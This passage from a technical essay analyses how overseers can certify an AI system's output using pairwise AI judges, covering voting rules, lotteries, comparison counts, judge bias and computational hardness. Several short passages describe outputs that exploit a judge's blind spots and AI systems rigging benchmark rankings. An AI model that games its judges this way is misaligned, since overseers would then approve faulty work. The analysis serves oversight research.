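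Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher rate of 68 percent for another judge, Qwen2.5-Max, but they measured something different. They counted the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer to any other and back. If the judge's preference changed with the order of the answers, they recorded a tie. In the example where C ties with both A and B, all three answers would count as non-transitive. Because a few ties can put most of the answers to a question in one group, the 68 percent isn't comparable to the rates for GPT-4-Turbo.

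Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the problem through training. They trained a smaller model on Qwen2.5-Max's judgements, once using all of them and once after removing the roughly 20 percent that conflicted with a tidied-up ranking. The smaller model's rate was 64 percent with all the data and 51 percent with the filtered data. Filtering made the model more consistent but hardly more accurate, as its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

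All these judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. Still, the measurements suggest that a judge that sees each pair in both orders will seldom produce a true cycle among three answers. Longer lists contain many more triples, so they may well contain cycles even if the rate per triple is low.

### Choosing at random

If no output beats all the others, one option is to draw the output by lot. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no other random choice beats on average. If the lottery picks candidate $i$ with probability $q_i$, it has to satisfy

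$$\sum_i q_i\, p_{i,j} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every rival } j,$$

where a candidate counts as having an even chance against itself. For the three overseers, the condition against A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} q_A + \tfrac{1}{3} q_B + \tfrac{2}{3} q_C \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to $q_C \ge q_B$. Similarly, the condition against B gives $q_A \ge q_C$, and the condition against C gives $q_B \ge q_A$. All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery picks each version with probability 1/3.

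In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the properties that make maximal lotteries attractive. Every table of win probabilities has a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Exact copies of a candidate split its probability and leave the other candidates' probabilities unchanged, whereas adding copies can reverse a ranking by Borda score.

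However, the probabilities are easy to misread. Suppose 20 reviewers rank three versions from best to worst. Eight rank them A, B, C, seven rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65 percent of the votes, B beats C with 75 percent, and C beats A with 60 percent.

| Version | Worst result | Borda score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
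| B | 0.35 | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.30 |

B has the best average but the smallest chance of being drawn. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's depends on C's fairly narrow win over A. The 0.50 for A is therefore its weight in a mixture that no candidate beats more than half the time, not the probability that A is the right choice.

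Maximal lotteries can also be unstable. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, while Spanish-speaking users have a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. Every win is by 80 percent to 20 percent. If 51 percent of users are English speakers, the maximal lottery for the pooled votes picks model 1 every time. If 49 percent are, it picks each of models 1 and 3 about half the time.

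Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate over a range of plausible populations. They tested it on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery always picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one divided its probability among four models, which raised the win rate in the group where it was lowest. The robust lottery can't guarantee a win rate above one half, and usually guarantees less. If one candidate at least ties with every rival in every plausible population, choosing it outright is optimal. Such a candidate comes close to a robust winner. But the study compares whole models over many prompts, where users can alternate between models, which isn't possible with a single release of payment software.

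### Training a model to play the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to training. A neural network estimates the probability that annotators prefer one response to another. Two language models then play a game in which each model's score is the estimated probability that annotators prefer its response to the other's. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the base model, the game's solution is a maximal lottery over every response the model could write.

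*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if there are no exact ties, the solution settles on one response if a Condorcet winner exists and otherwise mixes at least three. The paper treats this as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences, and that seems right for questions of opinion. A chatbot asked for the best holiday destination can reasonably give different people different answers.

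This guarantee is a weaker certificate than the one for a lottery over a short list, because it depends on the network's estimates, on training getting close to the solution, and on the drift penalty not moving the solution too far. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address errors in the estimates. They are concerned about "fragile consensus", where a response's lead is so slim that a small error could reverse it. Their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all opponents and all tables of win probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimated one.

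They measure distance by adding up, over all pairs, the KL divergence between the possible and the estimated win probability. Turning W's earlier 0.52 against Z into a tie takes a distance of 0.0008, while doing the same to its 0.80 against X takes 0.22, about 280 times as much. A certificate that allows for even modest errors would therefore have to treat the match with Z as undecided.

The worst-case result is a lower bound on how well the policy does, provided that the true probabilities lie within the chosen distance. In a simpler calculation for the three overseers, if every true win probability could be up to 0.05 lower than its estimate, the even lottery's guaranteed win rate against each version would fall from 50 to 46.7 percent. Ahmed and colleagues' bound is too hard to compute exactly, so they solve an easier problem whose answer may be too low but, apart from a small approximation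 error, is never too high. Their policy did better than ordinary Nash learning on most of their tests, including five of six set-ups for summarising text, but they note that these experiments "verify no guarantee".

### Committing to one output, or returning several

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) call this randomness undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In their version of the game, one player commits to an output and the other sees it before replying, so randomising no longer helps. Without drift penalties, the first player's best choice is the output whose worst result against any other is highest. With the 20 reviewers, that is A, whose worst result is a loss to C with 40 percent of the votes.

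Unlike a lottery, this supports the claim that no listed rival gets more than 60 percent of the votes against the chosen output, A. That certifies A, but to a lower standard than beating every rival, since A has a margin of −0.10. An overseer who only wants to avoid a badly beaten output might accept this. In the case of the three overseers, even this standard doesn't separate the versions, because each one loses to another by two to one.

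The overseer could also receive several outputs. A Condorcet winning set is a group of candidates such that, for every candidate outside it, more than half of the voters prefer at least one member of the group to that candidate. In the three overseers' cycle, any two versions form such a set. If the set is A and B, the first overseer prefers A to C, the second prefers B to C, and only the third prefers C to both.

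Charikar and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that such a set never needs more than six candidates, however many candidates and voters there are. Nguyen, Song and Lin lowered this to five in *A Few Good Choices* (2025). Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine had already shown that two are not always enough, so the smallest size that works for every election is three, four or five.

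*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* uses "Condorcet winning set" differently, to mean the smallest group in which every member beats everything outside it. That group can be as large as the whole list. In the three-way cycle, it contains all three versions.

The sets can be small because their guarantee is weaker. Suppose the set is A and B, and a new version D appears. Forty percent of voters rank the three versions A, D, B, another 40 percent rank them B, D, A, and the remaining 20 percent rank D first. The set withstands D because 80 percent of voters prefer something in it to D. But D beats both A and B by 60 to 40. The set therefore works well if each voter can take the version they like best, but if the company has to release one version to everyone, D would beat whichever member it picked.

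Certifying a set is also difficult in practice, because an overseer needs to know how each voter would choose among all the set's members and the rival. The table of win probabilities doesn't show whether the people who prefer A to D are the same people who prefer B to D. An overseer can get this information from a panel of reviewers or a list of criteria, but it is much less clear whether they can get it from a single noisy judge, whose answers on different pairs may not come from any one ranking.

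### Does a lottery certify the output it draws?

Suppose the company uses the even lottery and draws B. Two of the three overseers prefer A to B, and everyone knew before the draw that two of them would prefer some rival to whichever version came up. The lottery's guarantee applies to the average over draws, not to any single draw. The lottery may well be a fair way to settle a disagreement between three overseers with equal standing, since it favours none of them. But it gives an engineer deciding whether to approve B no evidence that B meets any standard.

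This randomness also differs from the chance of error in an ordinary certificate. If a procedure errs at most 5 percent of the time, its claim that W beats every rival is usually right, but the same claim about B is certainly wrong because no output beats all the others. Running the lottery for many releases wouldn't make that claim true, and would only give the company a record of doing at least as well on average as any fixed alternative.

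A procedure can be useful without naming a winner. Comparisons can certify that no version beats all the others by showing that every version loses to at least one other. For the three overseers, that takes three results: A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. The overseers then know they can stop looking for a Condorcet winner among these versions. If the cycle comes from the criteria, they also know they have to decide how to rank them. Once the judge ranks failed tests above readability and speed, A wins and the cycle is gone.

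For this to work, the procedure has to distinguish between two reasons for not naming a winner. It may have shown that every version loses to another, or it may have run out of comparisons before settling a close match such as W against Z. More comparisons could help settle the close match, but they won't remove an established cycle. If the procedure reports only "no winner" in both cases, the engineer can't tell whether more comparisons could help.

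Returning a set is informative in a similar way, as long as the record states which challenges the set has survived. The engineer can use the available time to check two or three versions instead of fifty, but still has to choose among outputs that the procedure couldn't separate and that they can't fully check.

Abstaining also has a drawback, because the company then keeps its current software. That is a sensible default if the change was meant to tidy the code, but not if it was meant to close a security hole. A cycle is only a pattern in the judge's preferences, so it doesn't show how many of the three versions work, if any.

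## How many comparisons does a certificate need when the candidates are listed?

Suppose the AI system writes eight versions of the payment software, and the judge is always correct and consistent. One comparison then settles each pair. There are 28 pairs, but the engineer doesn't need to compare all of them to find out whether one version beats the other seven.

A knockout tournament takes seven matches, because each match eliminates one version. The champion then plays the four rivals it has not yet met, which brings the total to 11. If it wins all four, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, because each of the other seven versions has already lost a match in the knockout. The engineer therefore doesn't have to assume that a Condorcet winner exists, though with that assumption the first seven matches would be enough to identify it.

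For $n$ candidates, the knockout takes $n-1$ matches. If the bracket is balanced, the champion has met at least $\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor$ rivals, where the brackets mean rounding down. The total is therefore at most

$$(n-1) + \big(n-1-\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor\big) = 2n - \lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor - 2.$$

For 100 candidates, this means comparing 192 of the 4,950 pairs. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) credits the result to Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) and notes that Procaccia rediscovered it in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008).

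With eight versions, no procedure can guarantee to finish in fewer than 11 matches. A judge can prolong the search by preferring, whenever two unbeaten versions meet, the one that has so far beaten fewer unbeaten versions. A version can then get its second such win only against a version that already has one, and its third only against a version that already has two. Getting $k$ of these wins takes at least $2^k$ versions, so with eight versions none can get more than three. The eventual winner has to beat all seven rivals, so at least four of them must already have lost to another version when it beats them. The winner didn't play in the matches where those four losses occurred, so the total is at least $7 + 4 = 11$.

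Other standards need more comparisons. Dey proves that finding the candidates with the most head-to-head wins, as the Copeland rule requires, can require comparing every pair. Suppose seven versions each beat three others, so that all seven tie for first place. If the engineer has left one pair unchecked, one version in that pair already has three wins and could get a fourth, which would break the tie. Finding which candidates a maximal lottery can pick also takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of $n$. An engineer who discovers a cycle and falls back on one of these rules may therefore need most of the comparisons that the knockout avoided. But if a small group of $k$ candidates beats everything outside it, the number of comparisons grows only as fast as $n$ times $k$, up to a logarithmic factor.

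### What a sceptic has to check

Finding the winner took 11 comparisons, but a sceptic has to check only the winner's own seven matches. The amount to check depends on the voting rule as well as the number of candidates. Contet and colleagues studied minimal supports, the smallest sets of votes that guarantee a winner, and worked out how large the smallest support can be under several rules. With eight candidates and five votes on each pair, there are 140 votes. Under the rule that picks the candidate with the best worst result, the smallest support has between 21 and 35 votes. For a Condorcet winner it has exactly 21, three against each rival, and under the Borda rule it has between 31 and 119. A Borda winner's certificate may therefore be nearly as long as the full record, because the winner's average can depend on nearly every vote.

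The engineer might also have to explain to a colleague why a version was rejected. If the standard is to beat every rival, one lost match is enough to explain the rejection. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, find the smallest records showing that a candidate must lose under other rules. With the same eight candidates and five votes per pair, these records need at most 24 votes under the best-worst-result rule and 36 under Borda.

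A short certificate is not necessarily a robust one. Three votes against each rival are enough to prove that a version won every match, whether the score was three to two or five to nothing each time. But a single changed vote would reverse a three-to-two win, while reversing a five-to-nothing win would take three.

### How many results have to change

The margin of victory measures this second property. It is the number of votes or match results that must change to unseat the winner. A study of AI benchmarks shows how much the choice of rule matters here too.

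*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the models are candidates and each dataset is a voter that ranks them. A developer can cheat by training a model on some of the datasets. For each model, the paper calculates the smallest number of datasets that would put it at the top of the leaderboard, assuming that training on a dataset produces a perfect score there and changes nothing else. This number is related to the margin of victory, but the cheat has to put one particular model first, whereas the margin of victory allows any rival to replace the winner.

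The data come from two benchmarks: MMLU, with 22 models and 57 school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
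| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Pairwise majority here means that the model does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. A model that comes first on half of them meets this standard however badly it does on the rest, which explains the figures near 50 percent. The average win rate, which ranks models in the same order as the Borda score if there are no ties, is harder to rig. If the leader beats 90 percent of models on an average dataset and a cheating developer's model beats 50 percent, the developer has to raise its model's average win rate by 40 points. Training on a dataset can raise the model's win rate on that dataset by about 50 points on average, so the developer has to train on about four-fifths of the datasets. An average of raw scores is easier to rig, because a perfect score can be far above what any honest model achieves.

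The advantage of the average win rate mostly disappears for models near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would be enough for 0.49 percent of models under the average win rate and 0.33 percent under pairwise majority. The uncertainty ranges overlap.

These results seem to favour the Borda score, although the earlier comparison with training showed that adding weak rivals easily inflates it. The two findings concern different kinds of cheating. Gordienko and colleagues hold the list of models fixed and let one model's scores change, and acknowledge that the average win rate depends on which models are on the list. An overseer who controls the list but suspects that the AI system knows the tests might prefer Borda. If the AI system also supplies the rivals, pairwise majorities are safer, although an output tailored to half of the tests could still win.

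### Adding noise

When a judge's answers vary, the margin also determines how much evidence is needed. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, studies how few votes someone can sample from an election and still predict the winner, if the margin of victory is at least a given share of the votes. For pairwise comparisons, a short calculation gives a usable estimate of the number needed.

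Suppose the engineer has provisionally chosen W from the eight versions, and asks the judge to compare W with Z $m$ times. Let $p$ be the true probability that the judge prefers W, and $\hat p$ the share of the $m$ judgements that go to W. If the judgements are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share is too high by $t$ or more:

$$P(\hat p \ge p + t) \le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

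The same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by $t$ or more.

The engineer wants to distinguish a real lead, where $p$ is at least $\tfrac12 + g$, from no lead, where $p$ is at most $\tfrac12$. A natural pass mark is halfway between, at $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{g}{2}$. For the test to go wrong in either direction, the observed share has to be off by at least $g/2$, which has a probability of at most $e^{-mg^2/2}$. W has to take this test against each of its $n-1$ rivals, so the chance that any of the tests goes wrong is at most $(n-1)\,e^{-mg^2/2}$. Setting this equal to the allowed error $d$ and solving for $m$ gives

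$$m = \frac{2\ln\big((n-1)/d\big)}{g^2}.$$

For eight versions, a lead of 0.10 and an error of 5 percent, this is $2\ln(140)/0.01$, or 989 judgements per rival after rounding up. Covering all seven rivals takes 6,923 judgements, compared with seven for a judge who never errs.

The size of the lead affects the number of judgements far more than anything else in the formula. A lead of 0.02, like W's over Z in the original table, would take 24,709 judgements per rival. Cutting the allowed error from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number per rival only from 989 to 1,771. Doubling the list to 16 versions raises it from 989 to 1,141, although there are then 15 rivals to test.

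If W leads every rival by at least 0.10, it gets its certificate at least 95 percent of the time. If some rival ties with W or beats it, W gets the certificate less than 1 percent of the time, because it would have to pass the test against that rival by mistake. The $n-1$ in the formula mainly protects a good version from failing one of its seven tests by bad luck. If W's smallest lead is between zero and 0.10, neither guarantee applies.

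Passing shows only that W beats every listed rival, not that its margin is 0.10. A company that requires W to win with probability 0.60 could raise the pass mark from 0.55 to 0.65, and the same 989 judgements would then distinguish a true win probability of 0.70 from one of 0.60.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 40 percent fewer judgements would do. The engineer can't save judgements by checking the running total and stopping as soon as it looks good enough, because each check is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. The judgements that made W look like the best of eight also can't be reused as evidence for it, because choosing the best-looking version favours lucky ones, and some of W's apparent lead may be luck. The engineer can instead select with one set of judgements and certify with a fresh set. The selection can then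 be quick and rough, because a bad choice will usually fail the tests.

### Spending the judgements where they count

Giving every rival 989 judgements is wasteful if some of them lose badly. Saad and colleagues describe a cost for the direct route that adapts to each rival,

$$\log(1/\delta) \sum_{j \ne W} \frac{1}{(p_{W,j} - \tfrac12)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. In the original table of four versions, W beats X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.52. The three terms of the sum are about 11, 25 and 2,500, so the close match with Z accounts for nearly 99 percent of the cost.

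The indirect route assumes that a winner exists and replaces that match with Z's heavy loss to X. The terms become about 11, 25 and 6, and their sum is about 60 times smaller.

The saving is also smaller if nobody knows in advance which rival beats Z. Saad and colleagues therefore count the comparisons needed to find a rival that beats Z separately from those needed to certify the defeat. If there are $K$ candidates and $s$ of them beat Z by at least $\Delta$, finding one of them takes about $K/(s\Delta^2)$ comparisons. With 100 versions and a lead $\Delta$ of 0.40, that is 625 comparisons if only one version beats Z by that much, and about 63 if ten do. It may take fewer comparisons to settle for a rival that beats Z less decisively but is easier to find.

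Their algorithm makes this trade-off without knowing the table. In each round, it gives every remaining candidate a two-part score. For the first part, it searches the whole list for an opponent that clearly beats the candidate and measures how badly the candidate loses to it. For the second, it estimates how the candidate does against some of its harder remaining opponents, leaving out the very hardest. The second part protects a true winner that nearly ties with one rival but beats most of the others easily. The algorithm then drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. Saad and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no procedure can need fewer comparisons.

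### Errors that repetition does not remove

All these counts assume that the judge's errors are independent, even when the same pair is judged again. If the judge instead misreads 10 percent of pairs and gives the same wrong answer every time, asking 989 times about one of those pairs produces 989 wrong answers. With seven rivals, and misreadings that are independent across pairs, the chance that at least one of W's matches is decided wrongly is 52 percent, however many times each pair is judged.

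The observed share is still very close to the judge's true probability of preferring W on that pair, consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. But that probability is zero or one because the judge gives the same wrong answer every time. The engineer needs a different source of evidence, such as a test run, another judge, or a changed question.

Changing the question can fix some biases, such as one caused by the order in which the judge sees two outputs. When Guan and Du compared solutions written by GPT-5.2, their AI judges picked the solution shown first only 32 to 36 percent of the time. Asking again in the same order would have measured this bias more precisely without removing it. Guan and Du therefore showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge's preference only if it was the same both times. If the preference changed, they assigned the vote at random, so the order added noise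 to the results instead of consistently favoring the second solution.

Guan and Du also tested whether varied judgments work better than repeated ones. They compared the full method, which uses five aspect judges, with tournaments in which a judge only said which solution was better, either once or five times per match. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly with eight GPT-5.2 solutions to choose from.

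| How the solution is selected | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Highest reward-model score | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Most approvals from the aspect judges | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Tournament, one general judgement | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 59.3 |
| Tournament, five general judgements | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
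| Tournament, five aspect judges | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

AIME and HMMT are school mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move. Asking the general question five times instead of once added 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Asking about five aspects, which takes the same number of judgements, added 4.7 to 16.0 points over asking the general question once. If a judge were right 80 percent of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote of five judgements would be right 94 percent of the time, so we would expect repetition to help more than it did. The small gain suggests that the judge mostly made the same mistakes each time, although repetition also can't help where none of the eight solutions is correct.

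### What the tournament achieves, and at what price

The third row of the table shows results for the same aspect judges without comparisons. Each judge reads one solution at a time and decides whether to approve it, and the solution with the most approvals wins. The tournament did better on all four tasks, which suggests that comparing solutions side by side helps the judges. On the HMMT problems, though, the advantage was 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to 8.6, which includes zero.

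Across three models and five tasks, including one on finding strong chess moves, the tournament had the best result in 14 of 15 cases. The gains were smaller where there was little room for improvement. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common answer was already right on 96.7 percent of the AIME problems, and the tournament's answer was right on 98.0 percent.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because none of the candidates was correct. With 16 solutions per problem, Guan and Du separated these cases from those where the tournament passed over a correct solution. For GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57 percent of problems had no correct solution, and the tournament passed over a correct one on only 1.1 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, 72 percent had no correct solution, but the tournament also passed over a correct one on 12.7 percent, so it found a correct solution for only about 55 percent of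 the problems that had one. The judges' high accuracy on school mathematics evidently doesn't carry over to harder questions, where an overseer would most need help.

A tournament with eight solutions takes 70 calls to the judges, because five judges each assess seven matches in two orders. The certificate in the Hoeffding calculation took 6,923 judgements, roughly 100 times as many, although a less important decision could need a lower standard of proof. After selecting a champion, the engineer could use another 40 calls to match it against the four solutions it never met. That would complete the 11 matches of the error-free procedure and might expose a weak champion, but there would be too few judgements per match to certify the result with a 5 percent error rate.

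More elaborate tournament formats made little difference to accuracy. On the chess-move task with GPT-5.2, eliminating a solution only after two losses raised accuracy from 70.0 to 72.3 percent, and a Swiss tournament, which pairs solutions with similar records, reached 70.3 percent. These small differences are plausible because the judges' preferences seldom form cycles.

The evidence has limits that matter for the payment software. Guan and Du did not test code, and most of their tasks have answers that are easy to check, unlike the work for which oversight is hardest. The judges also came from the same company as the model that wrote the solutions, except in the tests of one small model. The tournament can use up to about four times as much input text as the approval method, and it is slower because each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

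### When a knockout can be trusted

Guan and Du cite a theoretical result by Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2025), who showed that a knockout's chance of failure can be made as small as desired under two main assumptions. The model must have some chance of producing a correct output, and the judge must do better than chance when comparing a correct output with an incorrect one.

A simple version of the argument follows one correct output through the bracket. If it loses to another correct output, follow that one instead. The knockout then fails only if there was no correct output to begin with, or if the judges get one of the $\log_2 n$ matches on this path wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that an output is correct, and $\tfrac12 + h$ the probability that a single judgement favours the correct output over an incorrect one. If the majority of $m$ independent judgements decides each match, then

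$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-q)^n + \log_2(n)\, e^{-2mh^2}.$$

The second term again comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose one output in five is correct and the judge is right 80 percent of the time. With 32 outputs and 50 judgements per match, 1,550 judgements in total, the chance of failure is at most about 0.14 percent. This is a much stronger result than a guarantee of winning under the judge, since it concerns whether the output is correct.

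The weak point is the assumption that the judge is better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect output, and that its errors are independent from one judgement to the next. A judge that is always right on 80 percent of pairs and always wrong on the other 20 percent also has an average accuracy of 80 percent, but then the second term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. The accuracy of 78 to 92 percent that Guan and Du measured is an average over matches, so it doesn't show whether their judge's errors were independent or repeated on the same pairs. Their comparison of repetition with variety suggests that at least some were repeated.

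### Why more candidates can hurt

According to the formula, more candidates help because they make it more likely that at least one is correct. But if the judge has blind spots, more candidates also make it more likely that one exploits a blind spot.

Suppose 1 percent of the versions the AI system writes contain a fault that the judge mistakes for a strength, so that any such version beats every sound one. If the system writes one version, the engineer has a 1 percent chance of getting one with this fault. If it writes $n$ versions and the judge picks the winner, the chance is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 8 percent for eight versions and 63 percent for 100.

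To find the best number of versions, suppose also that 20 percent of versions are correct and that the remaining 79 percent have faults the judge recognises. The judge then picks a correct version if there is at least one correct version and none that fools it, which has probability

$$0.99^n - 0.79^n.$$

| Versions written | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 8 | 77% |
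| 14 | 83% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance peaks at 14 versions and then falls, so 100 versions are hardly better than two. These numbers are invented, and a real judge's blind spots may be rarer or less decisive. Guan and Du tried every number of solutions from one to 16 and found that accuracy generally improved with more, which doesn't rule out a peak beyond 16. They also cite work by Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues on how false positives, wrong answers that a checker accepts, can limit the accuracy of repeated sampling.

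Running the full certification doesn't protect against a version that fools the judge. If exactly one version on a list of 100 does so, it beats the other 99 under that judge and would probably pass every test. With a lead of 0.10 and a 5 percent error, the Hoeffding calculation requires 1,519 judgements for each of the 99 rivals, or about 150,000 in all.

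## How hard is it to certify an output against every possible rival?

The number of comparisons grows with the length of the candidate list, and the AI system could also have written versions that aren't on the list. There are $2^n$ possible outputs of $n$ bits. For 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, that is roughly $10^{30}$ outputs. A judge who made a billion comparisons a second would need about 40 trillion years to compare W with each of them once, and payment software is much longer than twelve characters. Certifying W against every possible rival therefore requires a method that doesn't compare it with each one.

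### Checking one output

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A computer can solve problems in the class P in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For problems in NP, a computer can at least check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, a way of setting its variables to true or false that makes the formula true. Finding a solution may be hard, but a computer can quickly check one it is given.

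coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. One example is "Does this formula have no solution?", because a single solution proves the answer is "no". No one knows of a type of short proof that would confirm a "yes" answer for every formula without a solution, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

"Does W beat every possible rival?" has the same form, because a single rival that beats W settles the question in the negative. The two questions are in fact linked more closely than that. Take any formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables, and let each rival be one way of setting them. The judge follows a fixed rule, under which W loses to a rival exactly when the rival's settings make the formula true. The judge can apply this rule quickly by filling in the values, and never makes a mistake. Then

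$$W \text{ beats every rival} \iff \varphi(y) \text{ is false for all } y \in \{0,1\}^n \iff \varphi \text{ has no solution}.$$

For example, suppose the formula requires four conditions: "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b". Each of the four possible settings of a and b breaks one condition, so W beats all four rivals. Without the last condition, the rival that sets both variables to true would satisfy the formula and beat W.

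We could therefore use a fast general method for certifying W to determine quickly whether any formula has no solution. Every problem in coNP can be translated into this question, so certifying W is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP. A better judge would not help, because this one is already fast and never wrong.

The rule in this construction is artificial, but ordinary votes can be just as hard to check. Suppose the payment software has three settings, and each of five reviewers prefers whichever version matches their wishes on more settings.

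| Reviewer | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on |
| 5 | on | on | on |

For each setting, three of the five reviewers want it on. Any version with a setting off would therefore lose to the same version with that setting on, so the version with everything on is the only possible Condorcet winner. It beats all six versions that have one or two settings off. But it loses to the version with everything off, because reviewers 1, 2 and 3 each want two of the three settings off. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and someone who tried only small changes to the all-on version would not discover this.

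*Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves that deciding whether such a vote has a Condorcet winner is coNP-hard when there can be many settings, even if all settings count equally and the number of voters is odd. In that case, the only possible winner is easy to find by taking the majority's choice on each setting, so all the difficulty lies in checking whether it beats every rival.

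Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, prove similar results for a company that has to assign interns to positions. Each board member names a preferred assignment and judges others by how much they overlap with it. In every voting model they studied, checking whether a proposed assignment is a Condorcet winner is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is coNP-hard. The models include one in which members prefer more overlap and others in which they approve or reject each assignment.

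Finding the assignment that does best on average is much easier, even among an astronomical number of possibilities. If board members prefer more overlap, a standard algorithm quickly finds the assignment with the highest total overlap, which Boehmer and Dierking relate to the Borda winner. A company can find this assignment and still have no fast way to check whether another would beat it head to head.

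### Does any winner exist?

Suppose the engineer has no W in mind and asks whether any output beats all the others:

$$\exists x \;\; \forall y \neq x : \; x \text{ beats } y.$$

Questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that, for all $y$, some quickly checkable condition holds?" make up a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first level, and each higher level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ are harder than anything in NP or coNP.

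Adding one output, D, to the earlier construction shows that deciding whether a winner exists is also coNP-hard. W beats D, and D beats every rival that represents a setting of the variables. If the formula has no solution, W still beats everything. If it has a solution, the rival that represents it beats W, so there is no winner, because D loses to W and every rival that represents a setting loses to D.

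However, the problem is probably not among the hardest in $\Sigma_2^P$. *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in $\Sigma_2^P$* (Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) places it in a smaller class, $S_2^P$, for any comparison rule that a computer can apply quickly. The argument relies on there being at most one winner.

The argument uses a result credited to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Suppose there are no ties and no winner. Some output beats at least half of the others, because the average output does. The procedure puts that output on a list, sets aside everything it beats, and repeats with what remains. Each round removes about half of the remaining outputs. When only one is left, the procedure adds any output that beats it to the list. For outputs of $n$ bits, the list has at most $n+1$ entries, and every possible output loses to at least one of them. For 100-bit outputs, a list of 101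 is therefore enough to show that none of the about $10^{30}$ possible outputs is a winner.

This gives a simple way to settle a dispute. An advocate names an output, a sceptic provides a list of 101 outputs, and the judge compares the advocate's output with each one on the list. If a winner exists, the advocate can name it and survive any list. If none exists, the sceptic can write a list that defeats any output, even before hearing the advocate's choice. Either way, the side that is right can win with 101 comparisons, but it must first find the winner or the list, which may be extremely hard.

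Gilboa and colleagues also show that deciding whether a winner exists is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve in polynomial time with a perfect solver for NP problems. If that computer could also use random numbers, it could decide whether a winner exists in polynomial time. Even when a single reviewer gives each output a numerical score, deciding whether one output scores higher than all the others is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such a solver and no random numbers. The same is true for a majority vote of two reviewers, and the exact difficulty for any fixed number above two is unknown.

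Small changes to the standard can make the question harder. Suppose the engineer instead wants an output that scores strictly higher than each rival on at least one of two criteria, such as speed and readability. Many outputs may qualify, and Gilboa and colleagues prove that deciding whether any does is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. They cite another such result for a voting problem where the winner only has to avoid losing to any rival. Deciding whether a winner exists in that problem is easier if the winner must beat every rival, even though that standard is harder to meet.

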